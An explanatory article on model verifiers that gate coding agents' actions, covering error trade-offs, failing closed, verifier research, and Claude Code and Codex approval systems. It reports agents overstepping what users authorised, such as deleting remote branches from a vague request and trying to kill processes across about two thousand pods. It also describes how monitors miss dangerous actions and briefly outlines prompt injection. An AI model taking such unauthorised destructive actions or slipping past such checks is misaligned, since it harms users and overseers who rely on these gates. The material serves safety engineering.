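# Using a second language model to verify another model's answers, and failing closed when the verifier is unavailable

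## What is a model verifier, and what does failing closed mean?

A model verifier is a language model that judges another language model's answer, or an action that the other model is about to take. Programs that act on a model's output, such as coding assistants that run commands on a developer's computer, use verifiers to stop bad output before it takes effect. Verifiers make mistakes, and sometimes they return no usable judgment because a server is down or a reply arrives garbled. A system fails closed if it treats a missing judgment as a refusal, and fails open if it treats it as permission.

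*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, includes an example of what a model verifier should stop. Anthropic adapted it from its log of real incidents. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel lines of work in a code project. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a remote server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete them. In Anthropic's newer design, a second model reads the command before the computer runs it. It should block this one because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

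The agent in this case is the *generator*, the model whose answer or proposed action is being checked. The second model is the *verifier*, a separate model call that judges that answer or action. Anthropic calls its verifier a classifier, and OpenAI calls its verifier a reviewer. The verifier's usable decision, accept or reject, is the *verdict*. The delete command waits at a *gate*, a point in a program that an answer or action cannot pass unless it is accepted.

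### Choosing, scoring and gating

Many verifiers help a program choose among several answers rather than decide whether to accept or reject one. In a method called best-of-N, a model writes several answers to the same problem, a verifier scores each one, and the program keeps the best. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that this method raised the share of problems solved by 9.5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, and by 18.5 and 21.3 points on two sets of contest mathematics.

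Researchers also use verifiers to score whole systems, for example to compare two chatbots on thousands of open-ended replies, too many for people to read. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises evidence that these model judges agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them.

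Gating differs from both because each verdict directly determines whether an action happens. The difference matters most when the verifier breaks. A program choosing among answers can manage without a verifier. In a comparison of selection methods, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) discarded a verifier's scores wherever they barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and took the most common answer instead. This happened in one of sixteen pairings of verifier and benchmark, where the majority vote got 33.3% correct, compared with 26.8% using the verifier's scores. A researcher who is missing a grade can run the grader again later, or leave the item out and report the omission. But a program gating a single delete command has no other answers to vote on. It must either run the command or not, and waiting means not running it. Only gating forces a decision when no verdict comes, so it is the main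 subject from here on.

### Other ways to check

It matters that the verifier is a separate call. If the user had typed "are you sure?" and the agent had thought again in the same conversation, that would have been self-review. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe self-review as unreliable without outside feedback. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give one reason from their work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. A second call has the narrower job of deciding whether one proposed action should run. Separation also lets the designer choose what the verifier reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the verifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a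 bad decision.

A separate call can still use the same model. OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent. Two calls to one model, or to two models with similar training, may share blind spots and so produce *correlated errors*, which are mistakes that fall on the same items more often than chance would predict.

Tests and permission rules are another kind of check. A person or a program writes them in advance, and the same input always gives the same result. A rule against deleting remote branches would have stopped the command without using a model. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a model verifier with a set of rules that its software had compiled in advance from a written policy, using a benchmark of airline tasks. The rules took about 3 microseconds per decision and needed no model calls at run time. The verifier needed 347 calls over 250 simulated runs and added 74% to the running time. The agents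 completed about as many tasks with either check, and the differences were not statistically significant.

A fixed rule can't take the conversation into account. The same command may come up whether or not the user wants the remote branches deleted, and a rule strict enough to protect users who don't will obstruct those who do. A model can consider the request, but it isn't guaranteed to give the same answer each time. Deployed agents tend to combine the two. Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out an order in which fixed rules decide the cases they can, and the verifier then handles most of the rest.

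The verifier often replaces the user who would otherwise answer the agent's requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the agent gains no new powers and only the party answering its requests changes. One drawback is that the verifier in the branch case has to infer from a few words which branches the user meant, whereas the user already knows. But the user has to be present and actually read the command. *Human review* is the opposite swap, in which a person decides in place of the verifier.

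### Two ways to be wrong

Set the verdict against the truth and there are four possible results.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is correct or harmless** | Right: the work goes on | *False rejection*: good work stops |
| **Item is wrong or dangerous** | *False acceptance*: the mistake takes effect | Right: the mistake stops at the gate |

The *miss rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous items that the verifier let through, out of all those it saw. The research literature mostly uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which swap meanings between fields. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a harmless action that the verifier blocks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, uses it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. One model verifier in that synthesis accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500,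 a set of mathematics problems, and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, but it was tested on different material, in which researchers had artificially corrupted the wrong answers.

Why does reducing one error usually increase the other? Suppose that the verifier gives each item a score *s*, and the program accepts the item if *s* is at least some threshold τ. Then

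- miss rate = P(*s* ≥ τ, given that the item is wrong)
- false rejection rate = P(*s* < τ, given that the item is right)

Raising the threshold τ lets fewer right and wrong answers through, so the miss rate falls or stays the same, while the false rejection rate rises or stays the same. Lowering τ does the reverse. Improving both rates at once requires a verifier whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly.

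A verifier that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but its instructions similarly affect how readily it blocks. Anthropic's verifier runs in two steps. The first is a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A slower call then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. This call can release actions but can't block new ones, so it can reduce false rejections only at the risk of more misses. With both steps, false rejections fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Anthropic measured its own product, and the miss rates are based on only 52 cases.

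A verifier that wrongly stops only 0.4% of harmless actions can still raise mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions under review were dangerous (an invented figure), the verifier would, at the rates above, stop about 8 of those 10 and about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six stops would be false alarms. OpenAI accepted a modest drop in the share of faults its code-reviewing model finds in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a check that raises too many.

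Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a model's claim through a series of small checks, and they prove bounds on the probabilities of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. As a made-up example, suppose each check has an even chance of exposing a false claim and a one in twenty chance of wrongly failing a true one. After five checks, a false claim survives with probability 0.5⁵, about 3%, and a true claim with probability 0.95⁵, about 77%.

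Repeated model reviews can do worse than that, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows in a theoretical model. In its worked example, a verifier accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The first few reviews in a row help. But the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones the verifier almost always accepts, while it keeps rejecting some right ones. The fifth review still helps very slightly, but each later one removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

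### When no verdict comes

The table above has two columns for the verifier's decision, accept and reject, but a program at a gate needs a third for *no verdict*. This covers every case where the program gets no usable decision, whether because of an outage, a timeout or output that it can't read.

A missing verdict does not show whether the action is safe. When a review times out, OpenAI's system reports the timeout to the agent separately from a denial and notes that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. A missing verdict also differs from an uncertain one. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes verifiers with two thresholds, where the program accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends anything in between to a more authoritative source. The designer has already decided where uncertain items go. In an outage there is no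 score to compare with the thresholds, and quite possibly nobody has decided what the program should do.

Suppose a programmer considers only two verdicts, "accept" and "reject", and writes code that stops on "reject" and otherwise runs the command. If the verifier times out, the verdict is not "reject", so the command runs and deletes the remote branches. If the code instead ran the command only on "accept" and otherwise stopped, the same timeout would leave the branches intact. The two versions behave identically while the verifier is working, so months of ordinary use won't reveal which one is in place. Either version determines what happens when there is no verdict, even though the programmer never considered that case.

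This is easy to do with real products. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes checks that users can attach to Claude Code's actions, including scripts that run before each command. Exit code 0 means the script found no problem, and exit code 2 blocks the command. By default, most other endings count as errors that do not block. These include exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, as well as cases where the script times out or never starts because its path was mistyped. The command then goes on to any other permission checks, as if the script had found no problem. The documentation warns about this, and recent versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that can be "block" or "continue". On most systems, the default is "continue".

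A system *fails closed* if it blocks an action when the verifier gives no verdict, so that the action waits, goes to a person or is cancelled. A system that *fails open* lets the action proceed unchecked, so it doesn't work as a gate during an outage. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues explicitly fails closed, since a review that reaches no verdict within its budget of rounds ends in rejection.

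Electric door locks present the same choice in a power cut. Greene, in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, explains the building trade's terms. A fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked in a power cut. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so anyone can walk in. Failing closed therefore corresponds to "fail secure", while "fail safe" means failing open, even though it sounds like the cautious option. Both terms describe only entry from the outside. With most products, people inside can get out whichever lock is fitted. Software can also limit what a failure blocks. While the verifier is down, the agent can keep reading files and listing branches, and only the deletion has to wait.

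## When can a second model tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Holding an action until the verifier returns a verdict is only worthwhile if the verdict carries some information about the action. People use model verifiers in the hope that checking an answer takes less skill, or at least less work, than producing it. Whether it does depends mostly on what the verifier can check the answer against.

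Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand means trying one prime after another, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes only one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factorisation as an example of this asymmetry between finding and checking an answer. Similarly, writing a correct software fix can take a long search through the code, but a single failing test is usually enough to show that a fix is wrong.

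Passing a test can be weak evidence that an answer is right. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) describes two earlier audits of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that a model solves by passing hidden tests. The audits found that many "solved" tasks either gave the solution away or had tests too weak to tell a correct repair from an incorrect one. Without those tasks, the share solved fell by more than half.

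The verifier loses this shortcut when it has nothing to check the answer against. Suppose an assistant writes that a supplier's contract runs out on 30 June, and the verifier can't open the contract. It can check that the date is consistent with the rest of the message, but to judge whether the date is true, it has to recall or guess the date itself, which is the same task the generator had. Questions about what a user wanted are harder still. In the branch case, the verifier can at best notice the ambiguity and stop.

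An early demonstration came from mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier and used it to apply best-of-N to grade-school problems. This improved results significantly, and the method gained more from additional training data than fine-tuning a model to solve the problems did.

### Difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength

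Zhou and colleagues measured when verification works. They used 15 language models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. They tested them on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, all with known answers. Each model wrote 64 responses to every problem. Each verifier then judged eight responses per problem from each generator, half of them right and half wrong where possible. For each judgment, it read the problem and one response, without the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A problem counted as hard if the models' average success rate on it was low.

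When a verifier ran out of space before reaching a verdict, the researchers scored the result as half an acceptance. That is reasonable when computing an average, but a gate must either allow a command or block it.

Verifiers accepted fewer of the right answers as problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one case, a small model correctly gave 1/3 as the probability that two bags of coloured balls end up with the same contents after a ball moves each way. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. Another model, which the researchers used to read the verifier's reasoning, identified solving mistakes of this kind in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems. Checking this way loses most of its advantage over solving, because the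 verifier has to be able to produce the answer itself.

Generator strength had the opposite effect, changing little about how right answers were judged and a great deal about how wrong ones were. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the gap wasn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, while strong models' wrong solutions tended to be internally consistent.

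This finding is awkward for anyone who wants to use a verifier as a gate on a capable agent. It held when the verifiers were models that reason at length before answering, and when the researchers added a 235-billion-parameter model. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from the study how well today's verifiers judge the answers of today's generators.

Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics.

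On hard reasoning questions, balanced accuracy was flat and below 50%. A verifier can do worse than chance if it solves the question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer, so its accuracy on right answers is 0%. When the generator is also wrong, both models are choosing from the same two wrong options, so they match about half the time. The verifier therefore accepts about half of the wrong answers and correctly rejects the rest. Its balanced accuracy is then (0% + 50%) / 2, or 25%.

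Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but they differed by about 10 points as verifiers on them. Being able to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to spot another model's mistake in it.

A larger verifier helps most on problems of medium difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators. This is only weak support for using the smaller verifier, because in those cases neither model raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points.

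The gains were larger with weaker generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5. On the same problems, adding GPT-4o as a verifier raised the small Qwen3-4B's score only slightly, from 93.8% to 95.4%, about level with GPT-4o answering alone (95.2%). Verifying took 193 GPT-4o tokens per response, compared with 482 for answering.

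### Combining weak verifiers

If no single verifier is good enough, several together might be. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers. Some are ordinary language models instructed to judge an answer, and others are reward models, which output only a score. Their individual success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points, so in a plain average the poor verifiers can outweigh the good ones. Weighting the average requires knowing how accurate each verifier is, and measuring that directly takes many answers already marked right or wrong.

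Weaver estimates it from how often the verifiers agree. It turns each score into a yes or no vote and drops the least informative verifiers. From a small marked sample, 1% of the data, it estimates π, the share of answers that are right. Let *a* be the probability that a verifier votes yes on a right answer and *b* its miss rate. If two verifiers' votes are independent once we know whether the answer is right, then

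P(verifiers 1 and 2 both vote yes) = π·*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − π)·*b*₁*b*₂

The program can count the left-hand side without knowing which answers are right. With 33 verifiers there are 528 such pairs and only 66 unknown values of *a* and *b*, so it can search for the values that fit best. Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to convert the votes on each answer into a probability that it is right, and picks the answer with the highest probability.

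Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, across four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

| How the program picks an answer | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Takes the first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Takes the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

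The bottom row shows the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 100. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between that share and a method's score. It measures how often the generator produced a right answer but the verifier failed to select one. Weaver cut the gap to 4.2 points, from 19.7 under majority voting. It also brought an older, cheaper model about level with OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86.7% with one answer per question.

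These results are encouraging for a gate, but the evidence is indirect. Weaver picks the best of 100 answers, and even the best may be wrong. A gate could in principle compare Weaver's probability with a threshold, but the results above don't show how often it would then let a wrong answer through. Adding verifiers also brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to biases the verifiers share on hard questions. Because of those shared biases, the formula's independence assumption doesn't hold on such questions.

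The computation required is another obstacle. Running the full set took 35.35 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each) per question. A small model trained to imitate Weaver kept about 98% of Weaver's performance using 1.01 exaFLOPs. The paper gives the saving as 99.97%, but its figures imply about 97%.

### What tools and context add

Another approach is to give the verifier something to check the answer against. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has an example in which a solution to a counting problem gives 5,884 as the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34. A verifier that only reads and reasons repeats the figure and accepts the solution, while one that can run Python gets 5,984 and rejects it.

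The Agentic Verifier makes two passes over a solution. A forward pass follows it from the premises to the conclusion, and a backward pass starts at the conclusion and checks whether the problem supports it. Each pass plans its checks, carries them out with up to three Python calls, and gives a verdict. To choose among answers, the program averages the two passes' confidence scores. When deciding whether to revise a solution, it keeps the solution only if both passes accept it.

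Given 128 candidate answers to each problem in MATH-500, the underlying 4-billion-parameter model picked a right one 72.4% of the time. Training and the two-pass procedure raised that to 77.4% without Python, and adding Python raised it to 79.0%. On questions from China's university entrance exam, the figures were 51.9%, 55.1% and 57.4%. Most of the improvement came from checking more methodically, and Python added about two points. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over one reward model. The gain over the best competing method on MATH-500 was 8.8 points, and that method did better on the easier GSM8K problems.

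The method also worked outside mathematics. It was tested on 150 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Unlike in the contract problem, the verifier could look up the source material, in this case by searching the web. It judged 66% of answers correctly, against 40% for the untrained base model, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of training. A full check took an average of 323 seconds on one graphics processor running many checks at once, compared with 119 for the base model, and few developers would wait five minutes for approval to run a command.

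For code, the most useful thing to check against is the rest of the program. Many reviewing models see only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight frontier models given only the diff detected 15–31% of the issues that people had flagged in 350 proposed changes. Another model scored the matches, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave OpenAI's code reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code. In the company's own evaluation, the reviewer then caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Extra information can improve both at once, which moving a threshold can't do.

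Even so, many apparent faults turn out to be misreadings of what the developer intended, which repository access can't fully settle. That is part of why the team traded some *recall*, the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, for fewer false alarms. They wanted each comment to be worth a developer's attention, and wrote its expected value as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

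Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real fault would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, the comment is worth making when 60*p* − 5 − 15(1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above about 27%. For a spelling mistake that would waste 2 minutes, no probability is high enough. If the fault would destroy a day's work, 480 minutes, the threshold drops to about 4%. A verifier using this formula would hold back in code review but stop irreversible deletions far more readily.

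The checks that OpenAI uses while training its code-writing models prioritize recall, because there is no developer for false alarms to annoy. They can also use extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer what the developer meant.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer found a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens the generator used. They say this is because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a change takes a few targeted checks. But the test included only faults that people had already found, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered. When they cut the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

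### Does review lead to more correct work?

A verdict can improve bad work as well as stop it if the generator gets the reasons and tries again. In *SWE-Review*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer to diagnose faults in software repairs and return the repairs for revision. They report 3.7 times the improvement from drawing fresh, independent attempts, at 6.7 times the efficiency. A breakdown on legofactory.pages.dev (2026) shows how much the improvement depended on which model wrote the first attempt.

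| Generator | Reviewer's accept/reject decisions that were right | Change in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (strongest) | 82.0% | +0.4 points |
| Coder-30B | 83.1% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B (weakest) | 87.2% | +8.3 points |

Much as in the mathematics experiments, the reviewer is less accurate, and much less useful, when the generator is strong. *SWE-Review and the Closed-Loop Imperative* (2026), a third-party blog post, cites gains of up to 29.4 points, so the benefit evidently also varies a good deal with the set-up.

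In other results, review made almost no difference. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) includes an exploratory study of 500 repair tasks in which a review pass followed written guidance. The repair passed the tests both with and without review on 405 tasks and failed both ways on 85, so the review changed the outcome of at most ten. It also rewrote 86 of the repairs that were already passing. In a smaller comparison of 44 tasks, the generator solved 33 without review, 33 with guided review and 32 with ordinary review. Both kinds of review in that comparison inherited the generator's messages, so they were closer to self-review than to a separate check, which may partly explain why they achieved so little.

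### From one answer to twenty steps

An agent rarely takes just one step, and small error rates add up. Suppose that 10% of a generator's answers are wrong, and that the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. The verifier accepts 20 of the wrong ones and 855 of the right ones, so 20 of the 875 accepted answers, about 2.3%, are wrong. In general, with *p* for the share of answers that are wrong, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false rejection rate,

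share of accepted answers that are wrong = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Now suppose a task has 20 independent steps. Without a verifier, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%. With the verifier, it falls to 1 − 0.977²⁰, about 37%, which is the chance that the verifier accepted at least one mistake.

The miss rate carries most of this result. The table keeps the other two rates fixed and changes only that.

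| Miss rate | Accepted answers that are wrong | Chance of an error in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 10% | 88% |
| 83% | 8.8% | 84% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 68% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 37% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 11% |

The 83% row uses the miss rate that Zhou and colleagues measured when Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics from Qwen3-32B. At that rate the verifier makes almost no difference, even though it would still stop 62 of every 1,000 answers.

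The calculation also assumes that every rejected answer leads to a fresh attempt with the same odds. At a 20% miss rate, the verifier rejects 125 of every 1,000 answers, so a 20-step task has about a 93% chance of at least one rejection and needs about 23 attempts in all. Retrying helps only if the generator doesn't repeat its mistake. If it gets a particular step wrong every time, each retry gives the verifier another chance to miss the error. With a 20% chance of a miss on each attempt, the wrong answer gets through within five attempts with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, about 67%.

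Independence between steps also matters, though the simple calculation may be too pessimistic in assuming it. If one misreading of the request causes all of a task's errors, the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks and more tasks finish without any. Dependence between the two models is more dangerous. The 20% miss rate is an average over some set of wrong answers, and a verifier that missed 20% of one model's mistakes may miss far more from a generator that shares its blind spots.

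## How do coding agents use a second model to approve their actions?

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps in a session. Most are harmless, such as reading a file or editing code that the user asked it to edit. Reviewing every step would be slow and would give the verifier more chances to block harmless actions by mistake. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both first decide which actions need a verdict, but they use different criteria.

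Both companies built these features partly because users were bypassing permission prompts. Claude Code has a flag, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that turns the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had written rules allowing every command that begins with `python`, and a Python program can do almost anything to a computer.

### One command through Claude Code

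In the branch example, the user has typed "clean up old branches", and the agent has issued a command to delete a set of branches on the remote server. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, up to three tiers of checks decide whether the command runs.

The first tier is a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, together with any rules the user has written. The delete command isn't on the list, but it might match a user's rule, since some people allow every shell command to avoid approval prompts. Claude Code sets such broad rules aside when auto mode starts, because otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to set aside will always be incomplete.

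The second tier lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control. The command to delete remote branches isn't a file edit, so it goes to the third tier, the classifier, along with other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works from a fixed template with three parts that users can change: what counts as trusted, what to block, and what exceptions to allow. By default, it trusts only the current project and has more than twenty blocking rules. Simon Willison's weblog note *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reproduces some of the rules from March, including one that covers deleting remote branches and force-pushing, which overwrites a remote branch's history.

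The template has the classifier check an action against the blocking rules, then the exceptions, and then the user's request. The delete command matches a blocking rule and no exception, so the decision depends on whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This user mentioned old branches but never asked the agent to delete a batch of remote ones, so the classifier should block the command. Similarly, "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise the agent to change anything.

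The classifier also has to judge what a command does, whatever it looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action.

The fast filter outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Most actions pass it and run immediately. The second call gets the same input, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning before the verdict. The server can therefore reuse nearly all of its processing from the first call.

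If the second call also blocks the command, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its attempt, along with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to bypass the block. It could, for instance, show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete. A false rejection therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session, as it would if the system halted on every denial.

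Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger case from inside the company. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

A separate filter guards against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page for the agent to follow. The filter scans the output of the agent's tools and, if the text looks like an injection attempt, adds a warning before the agent reads it. The classifier never receives this output. To succeed, an attack would have to get past the filter, steer the agent, and produce a command that the classifier approves as safe and consistent with the user's request.

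### Handing work to a subagent

An agent can pass part of a task to a *subagent*, another agent that works separately and reports back. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, which can mislead a verifier that relies on the user's words. Suppose the user asks the main agent to "clean up old branches", and the main agent tells the subagent to "delete every remote branch older than six months". To a verifier that read only the subagent's conversation, the deletion would appear to be fully authorised by an explicit order from the user.

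Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user typed and refuse the handoff. Each action the subagent then takes goes through the same tiers as the main agent's actions.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history, because the subagent may have read planted instructions halfway through an innocent task. If the classifier flags something, Claude Code still delivers the results to the main agent, but attaches a security warning. The subagent has already acted by then, so the warning can only affect what the main agent does next.

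### How often the classifier is wrong

The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test were *overeager* ones, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic also tried the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for example by posting secrets to a website or pushing code to an untrusted server.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
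|---|---|---|---|
| First call alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both calls | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Comparing the rows shows that the second call let through about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the leaks. It is useful for telling harmless actions from harmful ones, but it nearly tripled the misses on real overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be an underestimate, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore contains no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, and if the classifier tends to overlook those too, its real miss rate is higher.

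In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it recognised the danger of a force-push but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes) as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The classifier didn't check whether the apparent approval covered the damage that the particular action could do. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

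Anthropic says that whether the 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned the prompts off, but arguably a step back for someone who was carefully reading every command. It is unclear how many users read that carefully, and in Anthropic's later test, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions also has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁵) of at least one wrongful denial. The Gusto figure alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is stopping dangerous commands or only making its usual mistakes.

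### What has changed since March

Auto mode began as an optional preview and is now the default for most new users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the preview on 24 March, and the company opened auto mode to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from Claude Code version 2.1.283. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including unattended runs with no mode set.

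In March, Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code now sends its classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers review the agent's actions as part of its own model requests.

The new version also requires clearer consent, which addresses the most common kind of miss from March. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Saying "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user gave standing permission. This should reduce the misses, though users now have to be more exact about what they want. The 17% figure was measured before this change.

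In Claude Code, users can restrict the agent more easily than they can give it permission. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even where the default rules allow them. The classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation each time it checks an action. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it and may remove the user's message, in which case the restriction no longer applies.

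Claude Code's software also checks some facts itself and gives them to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the software checks whether any exists. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public or private, because sending code to the team's own repository may be routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak.

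The blocking rules that Willison reproduced in March prohibited pushing directly to a project's main branch because this skips review by colleagues. The current defaults allow it if the contents pass the other rules. Anthropic has also made one rule stricter, and now instructs the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. The March error rates therefore apply to an earlier model and an earlier set of rules.

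### The same command through Codex

Codex first runs the agent's commands in a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the computer enforces. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It can do anything within those limits without review. Deleting a remote branch requires contacting a server, so the sandbox blocks it and the agent has to ask permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

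With Auto-review switched on, that request goes to the reviewer, which returns a verdict and a rationale based on the user's intent, the surrounding context, a written security policy and the action's likely effect. The reviewer can first run read-only commands to gather more information, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Here it should deny the request, for much the same reasons as Anthropic's classifier.

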